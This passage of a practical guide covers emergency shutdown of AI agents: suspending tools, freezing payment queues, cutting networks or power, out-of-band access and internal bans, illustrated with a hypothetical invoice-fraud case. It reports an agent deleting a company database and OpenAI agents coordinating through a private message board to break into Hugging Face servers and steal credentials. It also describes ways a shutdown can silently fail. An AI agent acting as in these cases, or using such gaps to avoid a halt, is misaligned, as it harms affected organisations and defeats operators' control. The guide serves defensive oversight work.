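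Crane wrote his account while he believed three months of data were gone. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware confirmed. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, carried them out immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API. If the April request were repeated, PocketOS would have two days to suspend the token and cancel the deletion.

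The wholesaler should take the same precautions. The invoice agent has no reason to delete the supplier database, so its account shouldn't have permission to. The backups should be somewhere the agent has no credentials to access.

### What the six agencies recommend

The six-agency guidance came out the following month, in May 2026, and much of its advice would have applied at PocketOS. It recommends giving an agent only the privileges its task needs, limited to the exact resources, operations and period it requires. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, and the operator should keep a register of agents and deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Credentials should expire when the task ends. If an agent needs extra rights for part of a task, the operator should revoke them as soon as that part is finished.

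The guidance also describes a fault that can make a suspension fail without anyone noticing. Some systems check an agent's permissions once, when it starts, and store the result. In the agencies' example, a company's support agent gets broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the agent uses, and the agent keeps using its stored permissions to reach sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

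Stored permissions cause the same problem in an emergency. Moss could remove a permission and see the change on his screen, but the agent could keep using that permission until it restarts. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission at a central point for every request. Like the gateway in front of the inference servers, that point has to fail closed.

Two of the other recommendations apply to suspension. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, since an agent could otherwise restore tools that somebody took away. Operators should also set rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The wholesaler could follow the second recommendation by having its counting program block edits to the supplier database at the first suspicious change, long before the program halts the model.

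The agencies give no measurements of how well any of this works and set no time limit for revocation. But much of their guidance is security practice that predates AI agents, and the PocketOS case shows what can happen without it.

### The case against talking about off switches

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who used to lead work on machine learning ethics at X, said that presenting the attack as a need for a big off switch lets the industry avoid a structural problem. Zee News quotes her as saying the problem is that "agents are being given tools and credentials they do not need".

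The wholesaler illustrates her point. Its agent can edit suppliers' bank details, and the forger's scheme depends on that. But the company gets only two genuine changes a week, which a clerk could make in a few minutes after phoning the supplier. If the agent had never had this permission, it would have paid the forged invoices into the real suppliers' accounts, the forger would have got nothing, and nobody would have needed to wake Pickering.

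Unlike a suspension, a limit like this works even if nobody notices a problem. It also costs the company almost nothing. Chowdhury is right about the fraud this wholesaler fears most, and it should remove the permission before spending money on faster ways to suspend it.

But limits can't replace suspension, because a useful agent has to keep some power to do harm. The invoice agent must be able to queue payments, and with that permission alone it could misread £1,500 as £15,000 or pay the same invoice twice. A cap on each payment would catch some of these errors, but not a run of small ones. People also set limits wrongly, as Crane did when he stored a token whose powers he didn't know. Anyone who steals the agent's key can also use every permission the operator rightly gave it.

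Chowdhury also asks for independent testing and "effective shutdown capabilities", so her complaint is mainly about the order in which companies fix faults. The wholesaler can make both fixes within a week by removing the right to edit bank details and giving Moss a quick way to suspend the right to queue payments.

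## Freezing decisions before they take effect

If Gareth Moss suspends the invoice agent's tools at 2.20 a.m., the agent can't queue any more payments, but the payment software still sends the ones already in the queue to the bank at 2.30. It does this even if the model is halted, so somebody has to freeze the queue to stop those payments.

Other decisions also pass into systems that keep working without the model. A model that screens job applicants may have left 200 rejection emails in the mail server's outgoing queue. Another may have entered a dismissal in the personnel system, which will cancel the employee's door pass and stop her pay at midnight. A third may already have sent an order for 5,000 boxes to the supplier's computer.

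### Pending, reversible and irreversible decisions

How much a freeze can do depends on how far the decision has got.

| State of the decision | Examples | What a freeze does | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | A payment in the queue; a refusal that nobody has sent | Stops it from taking effect | Check it, then release or cancel it |
| Executed but reversible | A changed account number; a dismissal that the employer can withdraw; an order that the supplier hasn't packed | Stops whatever depends on it, such as the next payment to that account | Reverse each one |
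| Irreversible | Money that a thief has withdrawn; a job that has gone to another applicant | Prevents more of the same | Tell the people affected and compensate them |

Staff can easily overlook decisions that have taken effect but are still reversible. Gulf News notes that halting further changes to customer records doesn't correct those already made. Suppose Anita Shah, the head of finance, removes the false payments from the queue but forgets the forged account numbers in the supplier database. When the company pays the box supplier's next genuine invoice, the money will go to the thief.

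Some decisions can also be reversed only for a limited time. The bank may be able to recover a payment while the money is still in the thief's account, so Shah should ring the bank as soon as she learns that a batch containing false payments has gone out. An employer can withdraw a dismissal on Monday, but by Friday the employee may have signed with a competitor.

### How a hold works

A freeze needs a hold state, in which the decision exists but has no effect yet. The wholesaler's payment software could give every payment one of four statuses: queued, held, released or sent. The agent's credentials would let it add payments as "queued" and do nothing else to them. On the half hour, the software would change "queued" to "released" unless somebody had set a freeze, and then send the released payments to the bank.

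The software should send only payments marked "released". If it sent everything not marked "held", a crash in the part that applies holds would let the whole batch go through to the bank. The software should also check for the mark at the last step before sending, because a check made when the agent queues a payment would miss any changes made while the payment waits, including to the account number.

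Every payment also needs a marker that records the invoice, the time, the agent, the server that answered, and the version of the model. The marker should identify the model version by a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, because somebody can replace the weights and keep the file name. The checksum changes whenever the file does. The marker should also record the version of the agent's standing instructions, since a bad edit there can cause as much trouble as a bad model. Conventional software has to write the marker, because a model can output an incorrect version number.

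With markers in place, Shah can search for every payment that the agent made after a given time, or with a given version of the model. She needs to find both the sent payments, which she has to chase, and the held ones, which she has to check. If she doesn't know when the fault began, she should err on the side of starting the search too early, because checking a few dozen good payments takes an afternoon, while a bad one outside the search may never be found.

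Some payments can't wait for the search. A clerk can pay those by hand, using the original invoice and the account number on file before the fault. One clerk can keep up with only a tenth of the invoices, so finance should decide beforehand what counts as urgent. The clerk must also cancel the held copy of each payment, or the company will pay the supplier twice when Shah lifts the freeze.

### Three responses to the same fraud

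The forger's false payments enter the queue at £300 a minute. Suppose the fraud starts at 2 a.m., just after a batch has left. The next two batches then leave at 2.30 and 3.00. In each row below, the model also stops at the time shown.

| Response | False payments sent at 2.30 | False payments sent at 3.00 | False payments held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 2.22 | None | None | £6,600 |
| Freeze at 2.50 | £9,000 | None | £6,000 |
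| Halt the model at 2.50, without a freeze | £9,000 | £6,000 | None |

If Dawn Pickering, the on-call engineer, already had authority to freeze the queue, she would do so at 2.22, with no loss. If she had to ask, she would freeze it at 2.50, with a loss of £9,000. The earlier estimates of £6,600 and £15,000 were higher because they treated every queued payment as lost. Somebody who only halts the model at 2.50 has ten minutes left to freeze the queue and save the other £6,000, and may not realise it.

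By 2.50 the agent has handled 100 invoices since the fraud began. Ten were false, and payments for six of those have gone to the bank. The queue holds 40 payments worth £60,000, and only four of them are false, so the freeze also delays payment to 36 honest suppliers. A search for payments to accounts that changed that night would find the four false ones.

The 2.22 freeze prevented any loss because of lucky timing. If the fraud had started at 1.50 and Pickering had taken the same 22 minutes, £3,000 would have left in the 2 a.m. batch before she acted. A 22-minute response leads to an average loss of about £2,420 across all the minutes at which the fraud could start. In the worst case, a batch leaves just before the freeze with nearly all of the £6,600.

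The wholesaler can stop relying on luck by making every payment wait. If the software held each payment for two hours before adding it to a batch, a freeze at 2.50 would catch all £15,000, whatever the starting time. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way. Many suppliers give their customers 30 days to pay, so a wait of a full day would seldom matter, and it would let a clerk who notices something odd in the morning stop payments from the night before. But the queue would then hold about £4.3 million, so the company would have to guard it more carefully against tampering.

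### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading has the longest record with this problem, because trading software has sent out large numbers of decisions for decades. The case below and the EU rule after it both concerned conventional software that acted faster than its owners could follow, not language models.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the details in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but not the eighth. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the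 switch that had once turned it on.

The old function originally counted the shares it bought and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved that count elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. So when orders carrying the switch reached the eighth server, it kept sending out smaller orders even after the customer's order was filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

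The technology staff tried to find the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. Those servers also held the old function, so new orders now set it off there as well. If the wholesaler's engineers want to try a fix at 2.20 a.m., somebody should freeze the queue first.

Knight had also missed a warning. From 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the disabled function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30.

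A manual freeze would have recovered little at Knight, because exchanges filled the orders so quickly that few were left pending. Reversing a completed trade would also affect another party who did nothing wrong. Only an automatic hold could have acted in time, and SEC investigators found none on orders leaving the router. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but didn't compare the orders going out with those that had come in. One account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. It also held shares from other sources, so without a marker on each order, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

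The wholesaler can cheaply add the missing check to its payment software. Before each batch leaves, the software can compare the number of payments with the number of invoices and hold the batch if, for example, 60 invoices have produced 61 payments. This would catch an agent that pays the same invoice twice, but not the forger, whose payments all match an invoice.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), which was much smaller than its trading loss.

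### The EU's kill function for trading

Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", a way to cancel their orders in an emergency. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so it can cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

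The regulation also requires a firm's compliance staff, who check that it obeys the rules, to be able at all times to contact the people with access to the kill function, or to have access themselves. The wholesaler's accounts clerks likewise need to be able to reach someone at any time who can hold a batch.

According to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm with several trading systems doesn't need one button for all of them. It may combine switches with procedures, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately. For a company with separate queues for payments, letters and stock orders, this means that the holder should be able to freeze all three with one instruction, without having to justify it for each queue, even if three people have to carry it out.

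CQG's *Emergency Controls* shows what one software vendor built in response. A user can cancel orders by account, trader, algorithm and several other categories, and must confirm the request before it takes effect. Confirming takes a few seconds but makes sense for cancellation, since a wrong filter could cancel another client's orders. The wholesaler's freeze doesn't need confirmation because staff can undo a mistaken hold.

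Holding suits most business decisions better than cancelling. Traders cancel orders because price changes can turn a sensible order into a bad one within hours, but a £1,500 invoice is for the same amount the next day. Holding a decision also keeps the evidence in place.

A companion regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself. The wholesaler has no such right against its bank, but Shah can ask the bank now which number to ring if the payment software stops responding, and what the bank could block.

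### Why the engineer shouldn't hold the freeze

Shah has the authority to freeze decisions because she is responsible for the payments. A freeze leaves the machines running, and the people waiting for decisions bear the burden. Shah knows which of them can wait, and she can promise the others a date. For the same reason, the head of personnel should have the authority to freeze dismissals, and a senior clinician should have the authority to freeze treatment decisions.

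Engineers also have to find the fault during an incident, and without clear guidance on when to stop, they will keep trying repairs. On the morning of Knight's losses, the firm relied mainly on its technology team and had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. The SEC concluded that the team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Giving the power to freeze decisions to the person responsible for them is a problem because that person has the most to lose by admitting the decisions were wrong. One example comes from an Australian government welfare system that applied fixed rules and used no language model.

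### Ten months to pause a benefit rule

Unemployed Australians must attend appointments, apply for jobs and meet other conditions to keep their benefits. Until April 2022, officials had to cut or cancel the benefits of people who repeatedly failed to meet these conditions without a reasonable excuse. A new law then let officials choose whether to impose the penalty, but nobody changed the software. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system still cancelled the benefit as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse. The cancellations were unlawful because nobody had considered whether cancellation was the right response.

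Outside lawyers warned the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) of the problem in September 2023. The department's Secretary, its most senior official, paused the cancellations almost ten months later, on 4 July 2024, and job seekers bore the risk in the meantime. By law, the computer's decisions counted as the Secretary's own, so the Secretary was the right person to have the power to pause them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the first warning justified a pause, but found that draft legal advice in March 2024 certainly did.

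The system made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, and each cancellation cost the person four weeks' income. If the cancellations were spread evenly over time, roughly 350 came after the lawyers' warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) records that 604 people had received repayments totalling A$872,963.80 by December 2025, or about A$1,445 each. At that average, a pause in September 2023 would have cost the government about A$500,000 in benefits, much of which it has since had to repay.

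A company can guard against this reluctance by letting other people start a freeze and setting a deadline for the holder's decision. If Pickering holds a batch at night, Shah should have to lift the hold or confirm it in writing by, say, ten the next morning, so that she can't avoid the decision by doing nothing.

The Australian pause was also incomplete. Another 45 people lost their benefits automatically after it began, because a separate rule cancelled payments when people didn't get back in touch with their employment service within four weeks. The department paused that rule on 24 September 2024. Temporary suspensions of benefits still continued, at a rate of hundreds of thousands a quarter according to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which campaigns against the system. The wholesaler's freeze on supplier payments could have similar gaps, so before relying on it, the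 wholesaler should list every way its agent can send money out, including refunds and credit notes.

Repayment did not fully undo the harm caused by the cancellations. By one estimate that the Commonwealth Ombudsman cites, people on this benefit already live below the poverty line, and a refund in 2025 would have come too late to prevent an eviction in 2022. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. The Ombudsman judged the compensation process unfair, partly because it expected people to find old records to support further claims over the department's error.

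### When the freeze itself does harm

The freeze on cancellations has lasted more than two years. In August 2026, the department's Secretary, Duggan, stated in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that paused decisions would resume only once he was satisfied that they would comply with the law. DEWR restarted two kinds of decision on 26 October 2026 and expects to restart the rest, including the cancellations it paused first, in early 2027.

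A freeze can last that long because it holds back penalties, so the people affected keep their benefits in the meantime. A two-year freeze on approvals would leave applicants without income, even if the same department ran the same software and had the same doubts about it. Before anyone builds a freeze, the holder should therefore decide what happens to people while it lasts.

| Decision on hold | Who suffers from the delay | What to do meanwhile |
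|---|---|---|
| Payment to a supplier | Suppliers short of cash | Pay urgent invoices by hand |
| Cancellation of a benefit | Mainly the public purse | Keep paying |
| Approval of a benefit | The applicant, who may have no other income | Pay a provisional amount |
| Refusal of a job or a loan | The applicant, who can't appeal or look elsewhere | Tell the applicant that the decision is late, and why |
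| Booking of a hospital scan | Patients, some of them urgently | Have a nurse book the urgent cases |

Delay costs the wholesaler little. Even at 12% a year, interest on a £90,000 batch is about £30 a day, though the delay may be harder on a small supplier with wages to pay than that figure suggests.

Provisional payments will sometimes go to people who don't qualify. Suppose a benefits office freezes 100 approvals, five of which are wrong, and pays everyone A$800 for the first fortnight anyway. The mistakes cost A$4,000, some of which the office may recover. If it pays nobody, it saves that money but leaves 95 people who qualify with nothing to live on for two weeks.

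## Disconnecting the network, the machine or the power

Halting the model, suspending its tools and freezing its decisions all depend on software working as the operator set it up. If an attacker has taken over a server, or an engineer can no longer log in to it, somebody has to disconnect the network, the machine or the power. At the wholesaler, Gareth Moss, the IT manager, does this. If he can't be reached, Joe Tully, the night warehouse supervisor, may use the switch in the server room.

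### Five cuts, from a firewall rule to the plug

| Cut | Speed | Who else loses service | What evidence survives | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block outbound traffic | Seconds, at the firewall | Anyone whose work on those servers needs the internet | Everything | Remove the rule |
| Cut the link between the agent program and the inference server | Seconds, at the gateway between them | Everyone else who reaches the model through that gateway | Everything | Reopen the link; the agent program may resend old requests |
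| Isolate the machine | Seconds at the network switch; by hand, as long as the walk takes | Everyone who uses that machine | Memory and disk, unless a program on the machine erases them | Inspect the machine, then reconnect it |
| Suspend a virtual machine | Seconds to a few minutes | Everything inside that virtual machine | Memory, saved as a file, and disk | Examine a copy, then resume or rebuild |
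| Switch off the power | Seconds by remote control; by hand, as long as the walk takes | Everything on the same supply | The disk, perhaps with damaged files | Restart and check the files, which may take hours |

Blocking outbound traffic mainly protects people outside the company. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes a government-backed safety assessment in July 2026. Across 10 test runs, researchers found 19 instances of AI agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to attack an open-source software project. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no resulting harm.

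Moss should put the block on a firewall outside the AI servers, where the agent can't delete it. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so he also has to clear the existing ones.

An internet block wouldn't stop the invoice fraud. The agent would keep queueing false payments over the internal network, and the payment software, which the block doesn't cover, would send them to the bank.

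Cutting the link to the inference server has much the same effect as stopping the server in software, but Moss can do it without logging in to a machine he no longer trusts. Once he shuts down the gateway, no agent can reach the model on either server. If the agent program and the inference server run on the same machine and connect directly, there is no cable to unplug, which is another reason to run them on separate machines.

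Moss isolates a machine by turning off its port on the network switch, the box that connects the office's computers. That stops the agent from adding payments to the queue, though payments already there still need a freeze. He should turn off only the AI servers' ports. Many switches also power desk phones, cameras and door readers through their data cables, so switching off the whole box could cut power to the phone Tully needs.

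Trying to cut the power does not always stop a machine immediately. Many servers have two power supplies, and pulling one cord leaves them running on the other. A backup battery may keep both supplies going after somebody trips the circuit breaker. Switching off a desktop computer at the wall immediately stops an agent running on it, but a laptop would keep running until its battery ran out.

Servers can also turn themselves back on when power returns and restart the same services. Tully should therefore leave the cords unplugged and tape a note to the rack.

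### What disappears with the power

Cutting the power erases a computer's working memory, which may hold the agent's current task, log entries not yet saved to disk, open network connections and the keys the agent was using. Investigators can still read the disk, but they may not be able to tell what the agent was doing when it stopped.

The current US government advice, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that responders collect incident data and preserve its integrity and provenance. NIST left detailed instructions out of that edition because methods change too quickly for a fixed document. Its older *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) is more specific and puts network connections, login sessions and the contents of memory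 first in the order of collection.

Unlike cutting the power, suspending a virtual machine preserves its memory. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a physical one, called the host. When an engineer suspends it, the host stops the simulated processor and copies the memory to a file. At 500 megabytes a second, saving 16 gigabytes takes about half a minute, and the agent can't act during that time.

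Command names can be misleading. On some systems, "pause" or even "suspend" stops the processor but leaves the memory's contents in RAM, so a later power cut still erases them. Moss needs the command that writes those contents to a file, and he should find out which one that is before an emergency.

Local models usually run on graphics cards, and a host often can't save a virtual machine that has direct control of one. The wholesaler can work around this by running the agent program in a separate virtual machine without a graphics card. Investigators mostly need the agent program's memory, because the weights are already on disk.

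The saved file may contain passwords in readable form, so Moss should store it as carefully as the passwords themselves. He should also resume the machine only on an isolated network, because it will continue from the instruction where it stopped. An agent that was halfway through changing an account number would try to finish the change.

Tully should still cut the power if the agent is erasing the disk and nobody can suspend it quickly, because waiting would lose more evidence than it saved. According to NIST's forensics guide, a sudden power cut can also preserve temporary files that an orderly shutdown would delete. For most other faults, Tully would do better to unplug the network cables and leave the power on until Moss arrives. Coloured, labelled cables would make that instruction easy to follow at night.

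### A local model keeps working offline

Disconnecting an agent from the internet cuts it off from a hosted model but not from a local one. With its network cable unplugged, the invoice agent could still read the files on its own server, run commands, edit or delete logs and start scheduled jobs. It could also write 400 emails to suppliers, which the server would queue and then send all at once when somebody reconnected the cable.

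The machine may also have connections that nobody thought of, such as Wi-Fi, a mobile modem or a second cable to shared storage. People can also carry output from the disconnected machine to a connected one. If a clerk reads a forged account number off the screen and types it into the bank's website, the payment still goes to the thief.

Some programs react to losing the network. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), which the 2025 edition replaced, described a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine and, if it gets no answer, destroys the data on the disk of the computer it runs on. The guide warned responders not to assume that disconnecting a computer had prevented further damage.

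So isolation is a stopgap. Once the server is off the network, Moss should suspend the agent's virtual machine or stop the agent program from a keyboard attached to the server. He can't use his monitoring screen to check whether this worked, because an isolated server sends it nothing. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* similarly warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

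### The NCSC's four levels

The NCSC's interim advice dates from 20 August 2026 and will eventually be replaced by formal guidance, Infosecurity Magazine reports. According to Turner, the NCSC's call to "pull the plug" covers both cutting the power and having controls that quickly restrict an agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model.

Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out the four levels of network restriction:

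1. The agent has unrestricted access to the internet.
2. The agent can reach only an approved list of destinations.
3. The agent can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. The agent has no external access, and the model runs inside the sandbox, a contained environment that limits what the agent can reach.

The NCSC wants operators to block everything by default and then allow what the task requires. The levels describe normal operation, but an operator can also move to a stricter one in an emergency. This is easier with a local model, because a company that relies on a hosted model can't go beyond level 3 without losing access to the model. The wholesaler could move its agent from level 2 to level 4 and still ask it which invoices arrived that morning.

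How much level 4 protects depends on where the operator sets the sandbox boundary. If the wholesaler's sandbox includes the whole office, the agent can still reach the payment queue and the fraud continues. If it includes only the two AI servers, the agent can't queue a payment. This smaller sandbox is too strict for daily work but about right for an emergency.

Heaton argues that level 2 matters even for an agent that can only read. Besides leaking data through web addresses, such an agent can trigger a confirmation or a password reset just by fetching a page. His claim that a list of approved sites closes the leak seems too strong, because the agent could still leak data to an approved site that accepts files from anybody. A short list makes this much less likely, and it works without anyone having to notice a problem.

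Turner reports that, for particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers an isolated, disconnected environment the most robust choice, with tools and information downloaded in advance. Here the operator disconnects the network before the agent starts.

### Hugging Face stopped the attack, and OpenAI learned whose it was

Everything so far assumes that the operator knows its own agent is causing the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI didn't know that its own agent was responsible. It was roughly in the position of a local operator, since it ran its own models in its own research systems and no outside vendor could stop them.

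OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board of their own, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (recounted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

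Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that stopping it took two days from detection and that an open-weight Chinese model helped. A company that bans every AI model in the first minutes of an emergency may therefore lose a tool it needs to respond.

Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives most of the later dates.

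| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 | The attack on Hugging Face took place over this weekend |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed it; OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected |
| 19 | OpenAI identified an attack on its own internal systems and began revoking credentials |
| 20 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that it already had, and realised that the two incidents were the same |
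| 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

OpenAI thus took about nine days from the start of the attack to learn that the agents were its own, and Hugging Face's account was public for four of those days. According to The Record, Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, though its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

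Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems but could not stop the machines they ran on. Only OpenAI could do that, and a faster way to shut them down would not have helped while OpenAI did not know there was anything to shut down.

Axios reports that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach, and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of METR's report, covers events from 26 June onwards. Disconnecting the network at that stage might have prevented the attack. OpenAI's technical report states that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is OpenAI's own untested judgement, but if it is right, the company already had a suitable way to detect the incident and had not applied it to these agents.

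Outsiders have checked some of this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI redacted parts of the report, but the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI (2026) also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done in both companies' networks. Such checks are possible only if stopping a model doesn't destroy the evidence.

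Cutting the network doesn't cancel credentials that agents have already taken. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool. After isolating the AI servers, Moss should therefore replace every key they could have reached, starting with those that protect his logs and alarms. He should also check that the servers can't reach each other, because blocking only the internet would leave agents free to keep working together inside the building.

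The NCSC's advice also covers the nine-day gap. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that operators should make it easy for others to see where an agent's traffic comes from. Turner mentions using internet addresses whose owner anyone can look up and including identifying information in the agent's messages.

The wholesaler could add its name and a telephone number to every web request its agent makes. The number has to reach someone who can act, even at night. This wouldn't help against a thief who controls the agent and removes the contact details, but it would have suited a case like OpenAI's, where the owner would have wanted to know.

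Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, drew a broader conclusion from this and similar incidents in an NCSC statement: "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough."

### When somebody else holds the switch

The machine an operator would need to shut off often does other work too. One physical host may run the invoice agent's virtual machine alongside the company's email, so switching off the host stops both. Turner reports that the NCSC has a second scale for this, ranging from an agent that shares a machine with other work without any isolation to one on dedicated hardware. Dedicated hardware costs more, but it lets Moss cut the power without first checking what else will stop.

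Many companies keep their own servers in rented racks in someone else's data centre. The company has the authority to switch off its server, while the data centre's staff control the building, the electricity and sometimes the network. They will usually switch off a server at a customer's request, but only after checking who is calling, and they may take half an hour, which costs £9,000 in the invoice fraud.

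A remotely controlled power strip, which costs a few hundred pounds, lets Moss cut the power himself. He still needs the landlord's help if the strip fails, so the contract should state who may give the order, how the landlord will verify their identity and how fast its staff must respond. The order should identify the server by its label number and mention both power cords. Otherwise a technician may switch off a neighbour's machine or unplug only one of the cords.

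The same problem arises inside larger companies, where a separate team runs the network. Its staff may reasonably refuse to cut a connection when a stranger rings at night and says an AI is misbehaving. A standing order solves this by listing the ports that belong to the AI servers and requiring the network team to turn them off when any named holder asks, and to discuss it afterwards. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx said in Professional Security that someone has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

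The order should cover only those ports. If the caller wants to cut a link that also serves the warehouse, the network team should decide, because it knows what else will fail. If nobody on the team answers, the holder can cut power to the servers instead, which harms nobody else as long as the servers run only the AI.

### Sites with machinery

A badly chosen disconnection delays some deliveries at the wholesaler, but in a factory or a waterworks it can injure people. When engineers decide what to disconnect in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, they put safety and continuity first.

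Suppose a waterworks uses a local model to set how much chlorine a pump adds, and demand halves overnight. If somebody disconnects the model at dusk and the pump stays at its last setting, the water ends up with twice the intended dose. If the pump stops instead, the town gets untreated water. The pump's controller therefore needs its own fallback, such as a fixed rule that adds chlorine in proportion to the measured flow.

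The controller also needs a way to detect when to use the fallback. One common method is a heartbeat, a short message that the AI system sends every few seconds. When the messages stop, the controller switches to the fixed rule, whether the cause was an emergency cut or a loose cable. Heartbeats show only that the connection works, and a faulty model can keep sending them along with dangerous doses, so the controller should also reject any dose outside set limits.

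In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with agencies from Australia, the UK and several other countries. The agencies advise against using large language models to make safety decisions in operational technology. They also call for human oversight and failsafes that let the AI fail without disrupting critical operations. These principles are general, so each site still has to work out the effects of disconnecting a particular cable.

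The agencies also suggest sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. If the model only receives readings and a person enters any change, staff can disconnect it at any moment without interrupting the plant's operation. This is slower and gives up the constant small adjustments that many companies want AI for. For a pump that adds chlorine to drinking water, the safety seems worth the lost efficiency.

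Where the AI controls equipment directly, the shift operator should hold the disconnection control, since she knows what each machine is doing. The IT staff can tell her that the model has a fault, but she may need to finish a batch, open a valve or clear people from an area before anyone cuts the connection. The site should also mark the supplies that nobody may cut to stop a computer, including those for ventilation, alarms and the plant's separate safety system.

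People lose the ability to run equipment by hand if they never do it. If the only operator who remembers how to set the chlorine dose retired last year, the waterworks can't safely disconnect its model, even if its emergency plan allows it.

### A second way in

Moss usually manages the AI servers from home, over the network he may have to cut. If he turns off their ports, he also locks himself out and can't suspend the agent, save its memory or check that it has stopped.

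Out-of-band access gives Moss a separate route to the servers. Most business servers contain a management controller, a small computer with its own network port. It can show the server's screen and switch its power even when the server has crashed. Moss can connect these ports to a separate network with its own mobile internet link. He can then cut the ordinary network and still reach the servers through the separate one.

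An attacker would want to use that route too, so it needs its own passwords and a second identity check, neither of which should depend on the company's usual login service. The agent must not be able to use it either. On many servers, an administrator on the main machine can change the controller's settings, so Moss should turn that option off where the manufacturer allows it.

To keep engineers from locking themselves out, some network equipment can also cancel a change automatically after, say, ten minutes unless the engineer confirms it. This is helpful for routine work but dangerous in an emergency, because it would reconnect the agent while Moss was on the phone. He has to confirm the block as soon as he has checked that it works.

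The second route can fail along with the first. In October 2021 a mistaken command during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet. Its out-of-band network also went down, so the company had to send engineers to the buildings, where physical security slowed them down. Moss and Tully each need a metal key to the server room, because an electronic lock may depend on the network that one of them has just cut.

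## Prohibiting use, by internal order or by law

After Gareth Moss unplugs the AI servers, the invoice agent stays off only until somebody plugs them back in. To keep it off for a month, the wholesaler needs a prohibition, which covers every machine in the company, including laptops Moss has never seen, and lasts until somebody lifts it. But a prohibition can take a day to reach everyone and doesn't stop a program that is already running, so Moss has to halt the agent first. The prohibition then bars his colleagues from restarting it.

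### What an internal ban should say

Helen Brandt, the managing director, signs the wholesaler's bans because the whole staff has to obey them. In an emergency, the model is halted first, so nobody has to wait for her signature.

She can ban a version of a model, a use, or a group of users.

| What Brandt bans | Example | What staff may still do | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model version | Nobody may run version 2 of the invoice model | Run version 1 | They rename the file or convert it to another format |
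| A use | Nobody may ask any model for tax advice | Draft letters with the same model | They ask anyway and don't mention it |
| A group of users | Temporary staff may not use the invoice agent | Permanent staff carry on as before | They borrow a colleague's login |

Suppose an investigation finds that version 2 follows instructions that forgers hide in invoices. Brandt's order could read:

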